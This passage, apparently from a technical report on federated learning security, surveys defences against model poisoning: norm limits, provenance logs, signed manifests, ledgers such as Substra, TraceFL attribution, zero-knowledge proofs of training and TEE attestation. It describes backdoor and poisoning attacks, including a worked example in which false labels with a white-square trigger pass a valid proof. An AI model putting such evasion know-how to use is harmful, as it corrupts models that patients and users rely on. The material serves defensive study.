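Checking only a random sample of parameters cut the first figure from 154 to 9 seconds. The coordinator chooses the sample after the participants have committed to their updates, so they can't prepare for it. If at least 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 will miss all of them only once in 100 million attempts. An attack that changes very few parameters could still escape detection.

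In a complete training run of an 818,000-parameter model on Shakespeare's texts, RoFL with sampling took 1.3 times as long as ordinary secure aggregation. It took about six times as long for a smaller image model, which needed less time for the training itself.

Bottoni and colleagues criticise the proofs for requiring too much computing power and question whether the coordinator can decode the totals efficiently. The second objection seems weak, since decoding 262,000 totals took 0.39 seconds in the RoFL tests. Data transfer is a more serious obstacle. If it keeps growing in proportion to the model, each phone would have to transfer almost 2 GB per round for an update with 10 million parameters, the size of the largest Gboard models.

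RoFL also has the general weaknesses of norm limits. A persistent attacker can still plant a rare backdoor with small updates, and each fake identity can submit an update up to the limit. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) develops Sybil attacks against protocols of this type.

A program inside a TEE could also check updates without showing them to the operator. In Google's 2026 keyboard system, the servers compute the updates, so someone with a modified phone can upload false text but can no longer multiply an update by 100.

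### The dispute over realistic attack rates

In many experiments, the attacker controls a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include Google researchers, argue that attacking phones at this scale would be implausibly expensive. They estimate that Gboard has a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean taking over 250 million devices. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, but would have to break their security, avoid detection and keep the malicious software up to date. Someone able to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

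"Back to the Drawing Board: A Critical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Production Federated ..." (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) puts the realistic maximum share of compromised participants at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the devices. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's general accuracy had used 20% to 50%. At the lower rates, training still worked even when the server simply averaged the participants' updates. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% compromised, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

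The remaining damage is hard to judge because the paper contradicts itself. For model poisoning on handwritten characters, its introduction reports a drop from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its detailed results give a loss of about 2 percentage points. The evidence for a norm limit is more consistent. The limit kept the loss to 1 point or less at realistic rates of compromise, about as well as the more complicated rules did. In a test of the limit with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of participants compromised, the loss stayed below 5 points.

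These results don't settle the question of backdoors, which the paper doesn't cover. The eight Reddit users in the 2018 experiment were 0.01% of participants, the maximum that the sceptics consider realistic. But that attack faced no norm limit, and a limit would have made it much harder.

For hospitals and banks, the sceptics consider model poisoning impractical for different reasons: the institutions have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally, and an intruder would have to stay in the system for a long time. This is a judgement about incentives and security, not an experimental result. An intruder who plants a backdoor in one round doesn't need to stay long, and a single compromised member of a three-hospital project is a third of the participants.

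Later work partly supports the sceptics. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested published attacks on images, text and tables. They selected participants at random, let the attacker control 1% to 10% of them, and gave devices different speeds and connections. Attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several lost their effect or noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. They also found that scaling can reduce ordinary accuracy enough to expose the attacker, an effect that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had not observed.

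An attacker's success also depends heavily on which participants are randomly selected. If a project picks ten of its 100 participants per round, an attacker must control 71 of them to be 99% certain of having at least four in a given round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic in practice and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest participants continue training.

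Other researchers continue to find stronger attacks. *XFED* (2026) presents one in which the malicious participants don't need to coordinate. It worked against several defences in a simulation with 10,000 participants, 1% of whom trained in each round. But the lowest share of attackers tested was 1%, a hundred times the sceptics' maximum for model poisoning.

Even simple defences are rare in practice. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, and only three listed an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning. The sceptics got their reassuring results with norm limits, so those results don't apply to a project that hasn't set one.

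The cost of taking over phones also matters less if the attacker can poison public data instead. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that poisoning such data can cost no more than $100. Their experiment had only ten participants, so it doesn't show how the attack would work among millions of phones. But for a small consortium that fine-tunes a language model on text from the internet, where the text comes from may matter more than how well each member protects its computers.

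## Signed records of where training data came from

A consortium that fine-tunes a language model on public text needs to know where the text came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Hospitals need to know the same about their scans. On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on keeping such records, *AI Data Security*, together with the US agencies CISA and the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. *AI Data Security* lists ten practices for organisations that train or use AI systems. Most of them assume that the organisation can open its own training data, but the coordinator in federated learning can't open the data used to train the model.

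### What the guidance recommends

The first practice is to track provenance. An organisation should use authoritative sources where it can, and log where its data came from and how it moved through the system. The guidance recommends keeping this log in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but not change old ones. If somebody corrupts the data, the log should help to trace the corruption to its source.

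The organisation should also hash its data and sign the original version, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. The guidance recommends quantum-resistant signature methods and trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) for processing sensitive data. The organisation should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

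Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses that have expired and replace the images. According to the guidance, $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset to poison it, and in some cases $60 is enough. The dataset's curators can prevent this attack by publishing a hash of each original image, so that anyone who downloads a replacement can see that its hash is different and discard it.

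The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits pages just before the copy is made can get false text into it before other editors notice. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash of the published copy would not detect this, since the copy contained the false text from the start.

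The guidance covers federated learning in a single bullet point, in the practice on privacy. It briefly describes the method and recommends secure multi-party computation, the family of techniques that includes secure aggregation. It does not explain how a coordinator could check the provenance of data that the coordinator never receives.

### A signed list of 10,000 scans

Suppose hospital A prepares 10,000 scans for training. Its software hashes each scan together with its label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest. The manifest also records which machine produced each scan, when, and what the patient consented to. The hospital signs the manifest and sends it to the coordinator. With SHA-256, the 10,000 hashes take up only 320 KB.

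The hospital records every later change in a log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which links them in a chain. Here are the first three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Change | Scan's hash | Signed by | Hash of previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manifest of 10,000 scans added | – | Data manager | – |
| 2 | Scan 4,217 cropped to remove a name | 7c1e becomes b093 | Technician | 52fa |
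| 3 | Scan 808 deleted because consent ended | d46b removed | Data manager | e81c |

If an intruder changes one pixel in scan 12, the hospital's software hashes the scan again before the next training run, gets a result that doesn't match the manifest, and stops. If the intruder also changes the manifest, the signature no longer matches.

An intruder who has stolen the data manager's key can sign a new manifest, but this changes the hash of entry 1, which then no longer matches the hash recorded in entry 2 (52fa). To hide the change, the intruder would also have to rewrite entries 2 and 3, and would need the technician's key to sign entry 2. Even that would fail if hospital B or the coordinator had kept a copy of entry 3's original hash, because the rewritten entry would have a different one.

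According to the guidance, organisations may need to delete old material. If a patient exercises the right to have scan 808 deleted, Hospital A can delete it and keep the append-only log intact, because the log contains only the scan's hash.

### False data with valid signatures

Signature and hash checks don't catch mistakes made before signing. If a radiologist labels a tumour scan "no tumour" before the hospital signs the manifest, the hash covers the wrong label and every later check will pass.

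The data can also be genuine but unsuitable. Hospital A might sign 10,000 correctly labelled scans of adults for a model meant to diagnose children. A person reading the manifest might notice this if it lists the patients' ages, but a program that compares hashes won't. The hospital might also leave out the 2,000 most difficult of its 12,000 scans, and the manifest wouldn't show the omission. The guidance similarly says that content credentials, which are signed records of who created an image and how they edited it, provide context but can't establish whether the image is true.

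Finally, a hospital can sign one dataset and train on another. Hospital C, which wanted to raise the average to 10, could sign an accurate manifest of 10,000 genuine scans and still send its false update of 19, which was not computed from those scans.

An organisation that trains a model on its own servers can avoid this last problem by recomputing the hashes just before training starts. A federated coordinator has the manifest but not the scans, so it can check only the signature. Hospital A's software can recompute the hashes and report that they match, but a dishonest hospital can send the same report without checking anything. The local check therefore protects hospital A from intruders and careless staff, but doesn't protect the other hospitals if A is dishonest.

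The consortium could send an auditor to compare the scans with the manifest. This would show that the hospital holds the right data on the day of the visit, but not that it later trains on that data. The hospital could also run both the check and the training in a TEE and send the coordinator an attestation report. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that an update came from the listed data.

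The coordinator can still find duplicates by comparing manifests, because if hospitals A and B both list the same scan with the same label, the hashes are identical. The guidance warns that duplicates can distort a model. But anyone with a copy of a patient's scan could use the same comparison to find out which hospital treated that patient. Hospitals can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash, but then the coordinator can't find the duplicates.

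### A shared ledger for drug discovery

Substra is an open-source framework for federated learning that the company Owkin built around a shared log. Galtier and Marini (2019), in *Substra*, describe a network in which every organisation keeps an identical copy of a ledger and none can change it alone. The ledger runs on Hyperledger Fabric, a type of blockchain open only to invited members. It contains no training data, but it records these details:

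| Item | What the ledger records |
|---|---|
| Data | Its hash, the dataset it belongs to, and whether it is only for testing |
| Algorithm | Its hash, storage address, owner and permissions |
| Training task | The algorithm, the data and where it is stored, the hashes of the model before and after, and who requested the task |
| Test task | The model, the test data and who requested the task |

If hospital B asks to train an algorithm on hospital A's data, a program first checks A's permissions. If A hasn't given permission, the request never enters the ledger and A's computers don't act on it. Otherwise, A's computers download the algorithm, train the model and record the hash of the result. An auditor can later trace a finished model back through each training task to the hashes of the data.

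Galtier and Marini recognise that an attacker could train on biased data to corrupt a model. Substra stores intermediate models, so the partners can return to the version before the bad step. Galtier and Marini recommend testing the models on independent data to find that step. The partners can't identify it from the ledger, because hospital A's own computers supply the entries about A's data. A dishonest hospital that controls those computers could register one file and train on another.

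Substra also identifies organisations rather than individuals, so the ledger can show that a file came from hospital A but not which employee registered it. A hospital would need its own log to identify the employee. The NSA guidance recommends that each revision be signed by the person who made it.

The best-known use of Substra is MELLODDY, a three-year project that began in June 2019. Ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, for example whether they are toxic. The companies treat their test results as trade secrets. In Borfitz's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019), the project's industry leader called MELLODDY the first large-scale use of blockchain to learn from several preclinical datasets without pooling them.

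*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes federated models trained on data covering about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 types of test. These models were typically 4% better than a company's own model at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% better at estimating how active they were.

Kubermatic (2019), which managed part of the infrastructure, described a ledger distributed among the companies, with no central authority. Owkin's *Federated learning in healthcare* (May 2021) reported after the first training run that the ledger recorded permissions, access to data and every step of the computation. Any member could request the log at any time. An outside firm also audited the platform, and at least three of the companies had to review each later change to its code.

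The companies could therefore check which computations had taken place, but learn little about where the data came from. Each company prepared its data on its own premises, using a shared manual and a program that checked whether the values were plausible, and then removed the names of the tests and biological targets. The platform identified each test only by a column number, which the company alone could match to an experiment. A competitor could see that a training task had used a certain file, but not which experiment had produced the numbers in it.

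MELLODDY relied on incentives to deter companies from manipulating their data. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has no real reason to do this because it can damage its own model more than the other companies' models. This is plausible for a company that wants a good model, but incentives don't deter an intruder or prevent accidental errors in the laboratory.

An attacker with one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a particular compound was in that company's training data. The companies therefore used secure aggregation with an additional shared mask, which prevented the central server from reading even the total of their updates. As a result, the server could not measure whose data had improved the model or made it worse.

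Substra has since abandoned the distributed ledger. Its developers archived the ledger component in February 2024, and Substra's *hlf-k8s* lists 0.34.0 as the last version to use it. Substra's *Releases* shows that the next version's documentation removed all mention of the distributed mode. In the remaining mode, the program that coordinates training keeps its records in an ordinary Postgres database. Whoever runs the database could alter those records, but partners don't need a full blockchain to detect changes. In the example with 10,000 scans, hospital B only had to store the latest hash.

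### Tracing a wrong prediction to a participant

A provenance log tracks data forward into the model, but when a model makes a mistake, developers have to trace it back to the participant whose data caused it. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) presents a method for this that runs on the coordinator's server and requires no changes on the participants' side.

The method works because each weight in the shared model is an average of the participants' weights. Suppose a neuron receives the input 2, and the models from hospitals A, B and C have weights of 1, 2 and 6 for that input. If the hospitals have equal amounts of data, the shared model's weight is 3 and the neuron produces 3 × 2 = 6. Hospital A accounts for a third of 1 × 2, or 0.67, of that output, B for 1.33 and C for 4.

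TraceFL then considers how much the neuron matters for this prediction. It calculates the gradient c, which is how much the prediction would change if the neuron's output rose slightly. For a neuron with several inputs, participant k's contribution is

c · p_k · (w_k1 · z_1 + w_k2 · z_2 + …),

where p_k is the participant's share of the training data, the w's are its weights and the z's are the inputs. If c is 0.5, the three hospitals contribute 0.33, 0.67 and 2. TraceFL adds up the contributions from all neurons, giving later layers more weight, and converts the totals into scores that sum to 1. The participant with the highest score is the most likely source of the prediction.

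Gill and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of images and text, including images of colon tissue and abdominal CT scans. They used four types of neural network, the largest being an early GPT model with 117 million parameters. Ten participants trained in each round.

When the shared model's prediction was correct, TraceFL named a responsible participant 99% of the time. This test was fairly lenient because an answer counted as right if the named participant had any training data with the predicted label. If six of ten hospitals have such data, a random guess would be right 60% of the time.

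The test with wrong predictions is more convincing because only one participant was at fault. The researchers changed one label in that participant's data, for example from tissue around a tumour to fat. TraceFL identified the participant in 99.3% of cases on average, and in at least 94% in each of the 18 settings. An earlier method, FedDebug, averaged 32% on the image datasets and does not work on text. But the comparison favours TraceFL, because FedDebug looks for a faulty participant's model rather than the cause of one prediction, and it works best when participants have similar data.

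TraceFL also worked when the researchers added noise for differential privacy. At the highest of three noise levels, the shared model's accuracy was 89%, compared with 97% to 98% at the lower levels, but TraceFL still identified the right participant every time.

Like Krum and the median, TraceFL needs each participant's separate model, so it doesn't work with secure aggregation. MELLODDY could not have used it on its server without changes.

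TraceFL divides responsibility among the participants in a single round, but they all start from a shared model that earlier participants have influenced. If hospital C corrupts the model in round 10 and then leaves, someone analyzing round 40 might blame hospital A. The faulty participants in the experiment had wrong labels but didn't try to avoid detection, whereas a real attacker might. Tracing also can't begin until somebody notices a wrong prediction, which could take a long time if a backdoor responds only to a rare trigger.

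TraceFL can trace a prediction only as far as a participant, since the coordinator can't see individual records. If the model mistakes tumour tissue for fat and TraceFL points to Hospital A, the hospital could use its own log to look up who labelled its tumour samples and which other samples that person labelled.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these records a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in products that EU safety law covers. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires suitable practices for managing the data used to train, validate and test such systems. The practices must address how the developers collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of the collection. A hospital that trains a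 model on scans it made to treat patients would have to record that original purpose.

The Act also requires technical documentation, which according to VDE, a German engineering association, must include the origin and scope of each dataset, the procedures for labelling and cleaning, and a record of versions. The law doesn't prescribe hashes or signatures, so a project could comply with ordinary documents, although these would be easier to alter unnoticed.

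These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

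The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. In a federated project, the provider may have to document data that it isn't allowed to open, so it depends on what the hospitals tell it. It could require each hospital, by contract, to supply a signed manifest stating the data's origin, purpose of collection, labelling procedure and version. If a regulator later found that a statement was false, the signature would show which hospital had made it.

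## Proving that an update came from approved data

A signed manifest lists the scans that hospital C has promised to use, but it doesn't show that C trained on them. Researchers have tried to verify this while leaving the scans at the hospital. Some have the hospital provide a mathematical proof of its calculation. Others embed secret marks in the images, or run the training on hardware that reports which program it started.

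### Committing to the data and the rules

For a mathematical proof, the hospital first commits to its dataset by hashing each scan, combining the hashes in a tree like the one in Google's transparency log, and publishing only the root. With 10,000 scans, the root is 32 bytes long, and 14 more hashes are enough to show that a particular scan belongs to the tree. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a design for audio data, includes in each entry an identifier, the label, a hash of the recording and a hash of the features extracted from it. If somebody flips one label afterwards, the root changes and the training program does not start.

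Entries can also contain tags, such as the year of the scan or the terms of the patient's consent. The consortium can then set a rule that limits training to certain data, such as scans of adults who agreed to research, with at most 5% from any one clinic. It also fixes the starting model, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

The rule also has to cover the order of the scans. From 10,000 genuine scans, C could pick the few dozen that raise the parameter most and get an unusually large update while still computing it correctly. To prevent this, the consortium can draw a random number after C has committed and use it to choose the scans for each step.

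### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The hospital now has to show that it followed the rules without revealing any scans. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible. A simple one uses the toy numbers from the TLS handshake, where everyone works with powers of 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The hospital's secret is 3 and its public number is 10, the remainder of 5³. It can prove that it knows the secret as follows:

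1. The hospital picks a random number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8.
2. The checker picks a random challenge, 4.
3. The hospital multiplies the challenge by its secret, adds its random number and sends the result: 4 × 3 + 6 = 18.
4. The checker computes 5¹⁸ and 8 × 10⁴. Both leave a remainder of 6, so the proof is valid.

The checker can't work out the 3 from the 18 without knowing the 6. Someone without the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge but would fail on the others. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages usually replaces the checker's random challenge, so the proof is a single message that anyone can check later.

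A training step involves billions of additions and multiplications, so the checker also needs a shortcut. Suppose the correct gradient is the list 2, 5, 3, but C claims 2, 5, 1. The checker can turn the lists into the formulas 2 + 5r + 3r² and 2 + 5r + r², pick a random r from 0 to 100, and compare the remainders after dividing each result by 101. They match only if r is 0, so a single test catches the false claim 100 times out of 101. One test is also enough for a list with a million entries if r comes from a much larger range. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws r from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values.

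The system proves that steps of LoRA fine-tuning for language models were computed correctly. The checker doesn't have the correct gradient, so the proof works backwards through the calculation. It reduces a statement about each operation's result to one about its inputs, until only statements about committed values remain. For functions that are not sums or products, the trainer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table with 65,536 entries.

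In a federated project, the coordinator would check that the proof refers to the dataset root published before training, the model and rules for this round, and the update it received. The coordinator would learn nothing else about the scans. The proof could refer to a commitment to the update instead of the update itself, as RoFL's proofs of size do, so the project could keep using secure aggregation.

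### Minutes of proving for each training step

Liao and colleagues measured six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one data-centre GPU. For one step on one text, creating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds, so the participant does nearly all the work. They derived a mathematical limit showing that a false calculation has a negligible chance of passing, but did not test any attempts to cheat.

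For a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLoRA needs between 354 and 481 seconds, including commitments. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 at that size, without any training. The zkLoRA times look plausible by comparison, although the two set-ups may differ.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare their own system with four earlier ones. The table adds zkLoRA.

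| System | What it proves | Parameters | Commitments and proof | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 72 minutes | 30 seconds |
| DPproof | Training with differential privacy, simple model | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours, at the same time |
| ZKAudit | One training step, image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step, image model | 10.1 million | 18 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
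| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one text | 3 to 13 billion | 4.6 to 13.4 minutes | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's test score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 3 to 4 minutes | Under 0.5 seconds |

These systems ran on different hardware and processed different amounts of data per step, so the times are only a rough guide. At zkLoRA's rates, a hospital that trains on 1,000 texts one at a time would need about three days per round to prove its work for the smallest model and nine days per round for the slowest.

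Liang and colleagues consider proofs of every training step impractical for large language models. They propose instead that the trainer commit to the finished model, an auditor then pick test questions, and the trainer prove the model's score on them. The computation needed for the proof then no longer depends on the length of training. The times in the table are sums of separately measured operations on artificial data, not measurements of one complete proof. The auditor also learns nothing about the training data from a good score, and would notice a backdoor only if the test questions happened to contain its trigger.

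*ZKPROV* (2025) aims to show that an answer comes from a model trained on an authorised dataset. Creating the proof took 0.84 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. This is presumably far too little time to prove the training steps, so the guarantee must be weaker than zkLoRA's.

Proofs are easier for small models, but they can still take longer than the training. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a federated design, a proof about a small model for handwritten digits takes 76 seconds on a GPU, while one pass through the training data takes 24 to 30 seconds. Participants can submit their proofs up to two passes late.

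A coordinator can use the same technique to prove that it processed the updates correctly. The signatures proposed by Bottoni and colleagues let participants check the coordinator's sum. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the coordinator prove that it rejected outliers by a published rule and averaged the rest correctly. In this design, the coordinator sees every update, and the proof doesn't cover the data used to produce the updates.

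### Replaying a random sample of steps

An approach that takes less computation is to log the training and recompute parts of it. In an early version, proof of learning, the trainer saves the batches and intermediate models, and a checker repeats some of the steps. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a dishonest trainer could "spoof" such a log by constructing a different sequence of batches that ends at the same model, so that the log lists data the trainer never used.

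*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to make a training log harder to fake. A program on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the model, the optimiser's state and the data at every step, and signs the entries in a chain. It also replays randomly chosen steps to check that they give the recorded result. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use. The researchers also tested the system on a smaller model by replacing, adding and removing training data. With 1% of the steps replayed, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to poison the model.

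The method suits one long training run better than federated learning. If hospital C takes ten steps in a round and cheats in all of them, replaying 1% of steps has a less than 10% chance of catching it in that round, and one round can be enough to plant a backdoor. The consortium could have every step replayed, which would roughly double the computation but still require far less than a zero-knowledge proof.

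The other hospitals would also have to trust the recording program, which runs on C's own computer. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the code to hide how it works, and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it, but a determined attacker with full control of the machine would have plenty of time to try.

### Secret marks in the images

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has participants mark the images themselves. The marks refer to the electricity grid, whose frequency is nominally 50 or 60 hertz but constantly fluctuates slightly. These fluctuations leave traces in audio and video recordings, so investigators can date a recording by comparing it with a reference log.

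Hospital A combines the time, the place and the identifier of the regional server that logs the grid's frequency with a secret key in a keyed hash to produce a 64-bit watermark. The watermark does not include the frequency fluctuations themselves. A neural network then hides the watermark in the image, mostly in textured areas where people are unlikely to notice it.

To check an image, a second network extracts the bits. The organisation that runs the reference servers looks up the claimed time and place, repeats the keyed hash and compares the results. It needs a copy of the hospital's key to do this, so it could also forge a mark, which a checker can't do with digital signatures.

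Liu and colleagues replaced 100 of 1,000 marked photographs with other images in one test and added 100 unmarked photographs in another. The check found all the foreign images and raised no false alarms. This shows that the check can distinguish images with a valid mark from images without one, but neither test included forged or copied marks.

Ordinary processing damages some bits. After JPEG compression at medium quality, the network still read 98% of the bits correctly, but the comparison as described requires all 64 to match. If bit errors are independent, only about 28% of the compressed images would pass. The checker could accept near matches, but this would make a mark easier to guess.

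Deliberate removal worked much better, as an existing attack that regenerates the image with a diffusion model cut the detection rate from 100% to 2%. Liu and colleagues argue that the attack isn't fully successful because people can see changes in the background, but someone without the original to compare may not notice them. Removal mainly helps a thief who wants to hide where images came from, whereas a dishonest participant wants a valid mark on false data.

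The participant can do this easily, because it places the marks and holds the key. Hospital C can take a fabricated scan, add today's date and its own location, and mark it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid mark shows only that somebody with the key vouched for the time and place. They also warn that an attacker could copy a mark from a leaked image to another, because the mark doesn't depend on the image's content. They suggest including a fingerprint of the content in future versions.

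In the second part of the design, each participant proves in zero knowledge that its update stays within size limits and points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. In a simulated attack on a small image model, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 19.5% without these checks and was 80.1% with them. In another test, 4% to 5% of malicious updates still passed the checks. Without an attack, the marks and checks together reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. For models with up to 62,000 parameters, each added proof took a participant less than 0.2 seconds.

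The proofs don't show that the participant computed its update from marked images, and the coordinator never receives the images to check them. Hospital C could keep a folder of properly marked scans and train on another folder. The marks are more useful for tracing images that leave a hospital than for checking what goes into the model.

### Attested training programs in OpenFL

OpenFL is an open-source framework for federated learning. Parvanov and Shah, two Intel engineers, describe how hospitals can run its training program inside SGX, Intel's hardware-based TEE. A tool called Gramine lets the program run there unmodified. When the program starts, the chip signs a measurement of the software, as in Google's keyboard system. Intel's attestation service compares the measurement with the consortium's policy and issues a signed token, which the coordinator and the other hospitals can check.

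The coordinator then knows which program started at hospital C. If the program trains correctly and the enclave remains secure, C can't multiply its update by 30 or make one up. But C still supplies the scans, so to tie the update to a dataset, the program has to check them against the committed root before training. Parvanov and Shah say that attestation can cover configuration files and input data, so the consortium could include the root in the measurement. This would establish much the same thing as a proof of training, but without the minutes of extra computation for every step.

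Another proposal is to encrypt the dataset and give the key only to an attested program. This protects the data from unapproved code, but it doesn't by itself stop an approved program from reading other data.

The coordinator has to trust Intel, which makes the chip and runs the attestation service. It also has to trust hospital C not to attack the hardware, which is in C's own building. In Google's system, a phone owner has to trust the data centre's operator in the same way. In OpenFL, the coordinator has to trust every participant it wants to check, because each one operates its own hardware.

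Parvanov and Shah describe the slowdown from TEEs as minimal but give no measurements. The farm project's figure can't be used to estimate it, since that project's training ran outside the TEE. Hospitals also need suitable Intel processors, and somebody has to keep checking the tokens as policies change. Attested TLS would automate this checking by building it into the encrypted connection.

| Approach | What it establishes | Whom the coordinator has to trust | Reported cost |
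|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training | The update follows from the committed data and the agreed program | Nobody for the calculation; the hospital for the data | 5 to 13 minutes per step on one text |
| Replayed log | A random sample of steps followed the program | The recording program on the hospital's computer, and the hospital for the data | Up to 19% more training time |
| Watermark and limits | A key holder vouched for an image's time and place; separately, the update is within limits | The hospital and the operator of the reference servers | Up to 0.4 points of accuracy; under 0.2 seconds per proof for small models |
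| Attested program | The approved program started on a genuine chip | Intel, and the hospital for its data and hardware | No figures |

### A valid proof from false labels

Suppose hospital C has 10,000 genuine scans and wants the model to miss certain tumours. It adds a small white square to 500 scans that show tumours and changes their labels to "no tumour". Then it commits to the altered dataset, trains exactly as agreed and creates a zero-knowledge proof. The root matches, every scan used belongs to the tree, and the arithmetic is correct, so the coordinator accepts an update that trains the model to overlook tumours when a scan contains a white square.

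This is not a flaw in the cryptography. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to a method based on decision trees, defines them as guaranteeing that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training procedure yields the model. The definition does not require the data to be true, and the hospital may not even know that its data is false. The honest participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could all have supplied valid proofs for their poisoned public text.

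The proof still stops C from sending 19 without data that produces it, or from scaling up a malicious update to replace the model. C can attack only through its training data, a method that was far less effective in the 2018 backdoor experiments.

The coordinator can also use the commitment to ask about the data. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, ZKAudit lets an auditor choose a calculation to run on the committed data and get the result with a proof that it is correct. The coordinator could ask what share of C's scans have the label "no tumour", or how many contain a bright square in a corner. The second question would expose this attack, but only somebody who already suspected a square would ask it. Each answer also reveals a little about the hospital's data.

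Lawfulness raises a similar problem. If C tags every scan "consent given", the proof can confirm that the program used only scans with this tag, but the tag is C's own statement. The consortium could require a signature from the ethics committee or, for licensed text, from the publisher. Someone would still have to decide whether the permission covers this use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that checking copyright compliance may require new legal frameworks as well as technical ones.

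### Signing at the instrument

One reply is for each scanner to sign every image as it records it, using a private key in its hardware, before anyone at the hospital can change the image. The consortium's rule would then accept only scans signed by a registered scanner, so C could no longer invent scans or paint white squares on them. *Poisoned Acoustics* extends the idea to later processing by having each stage sign its output and the next stage check the signature before it continues.

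The scanner cannot sign the diagnosis label, though, because a radiologist adds it later. The radiologist could sign it with a personal key, which would show who was responsible for an error but wouldn't prevent it. In the example, C could change the labels and leave the images alone.

Legitimate processing also breaks the scanner's signature, because cropping a scan to remove the patient's name changes its hash. The cropping software can sign the new version, but the hospital controls that software and may be able to make it sign something else. Alternatively, the hospital could prove in zero knowledge that the new image is a cropped version of a signed one, though this requires more computation.

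A signature also shows only that the scanner recorded something. C could scan a test object or enter the wrong patient's details, and the signature would still be valid. The owner of the scanner has physical access to it and might extract its key. Older scanners have no key, so a rule requiring signatures would exclude their images, perhaps including years of records on rare diseases.

Text often doesn't come from an instrument that could sign it. A doctor could sign a letter, but the signature would confirm who wrote it, not whether the diagnosis is right. A website could sign the text it publishes, but in an attack like the one on Wikipedia's copies, it would sign the false passages too.
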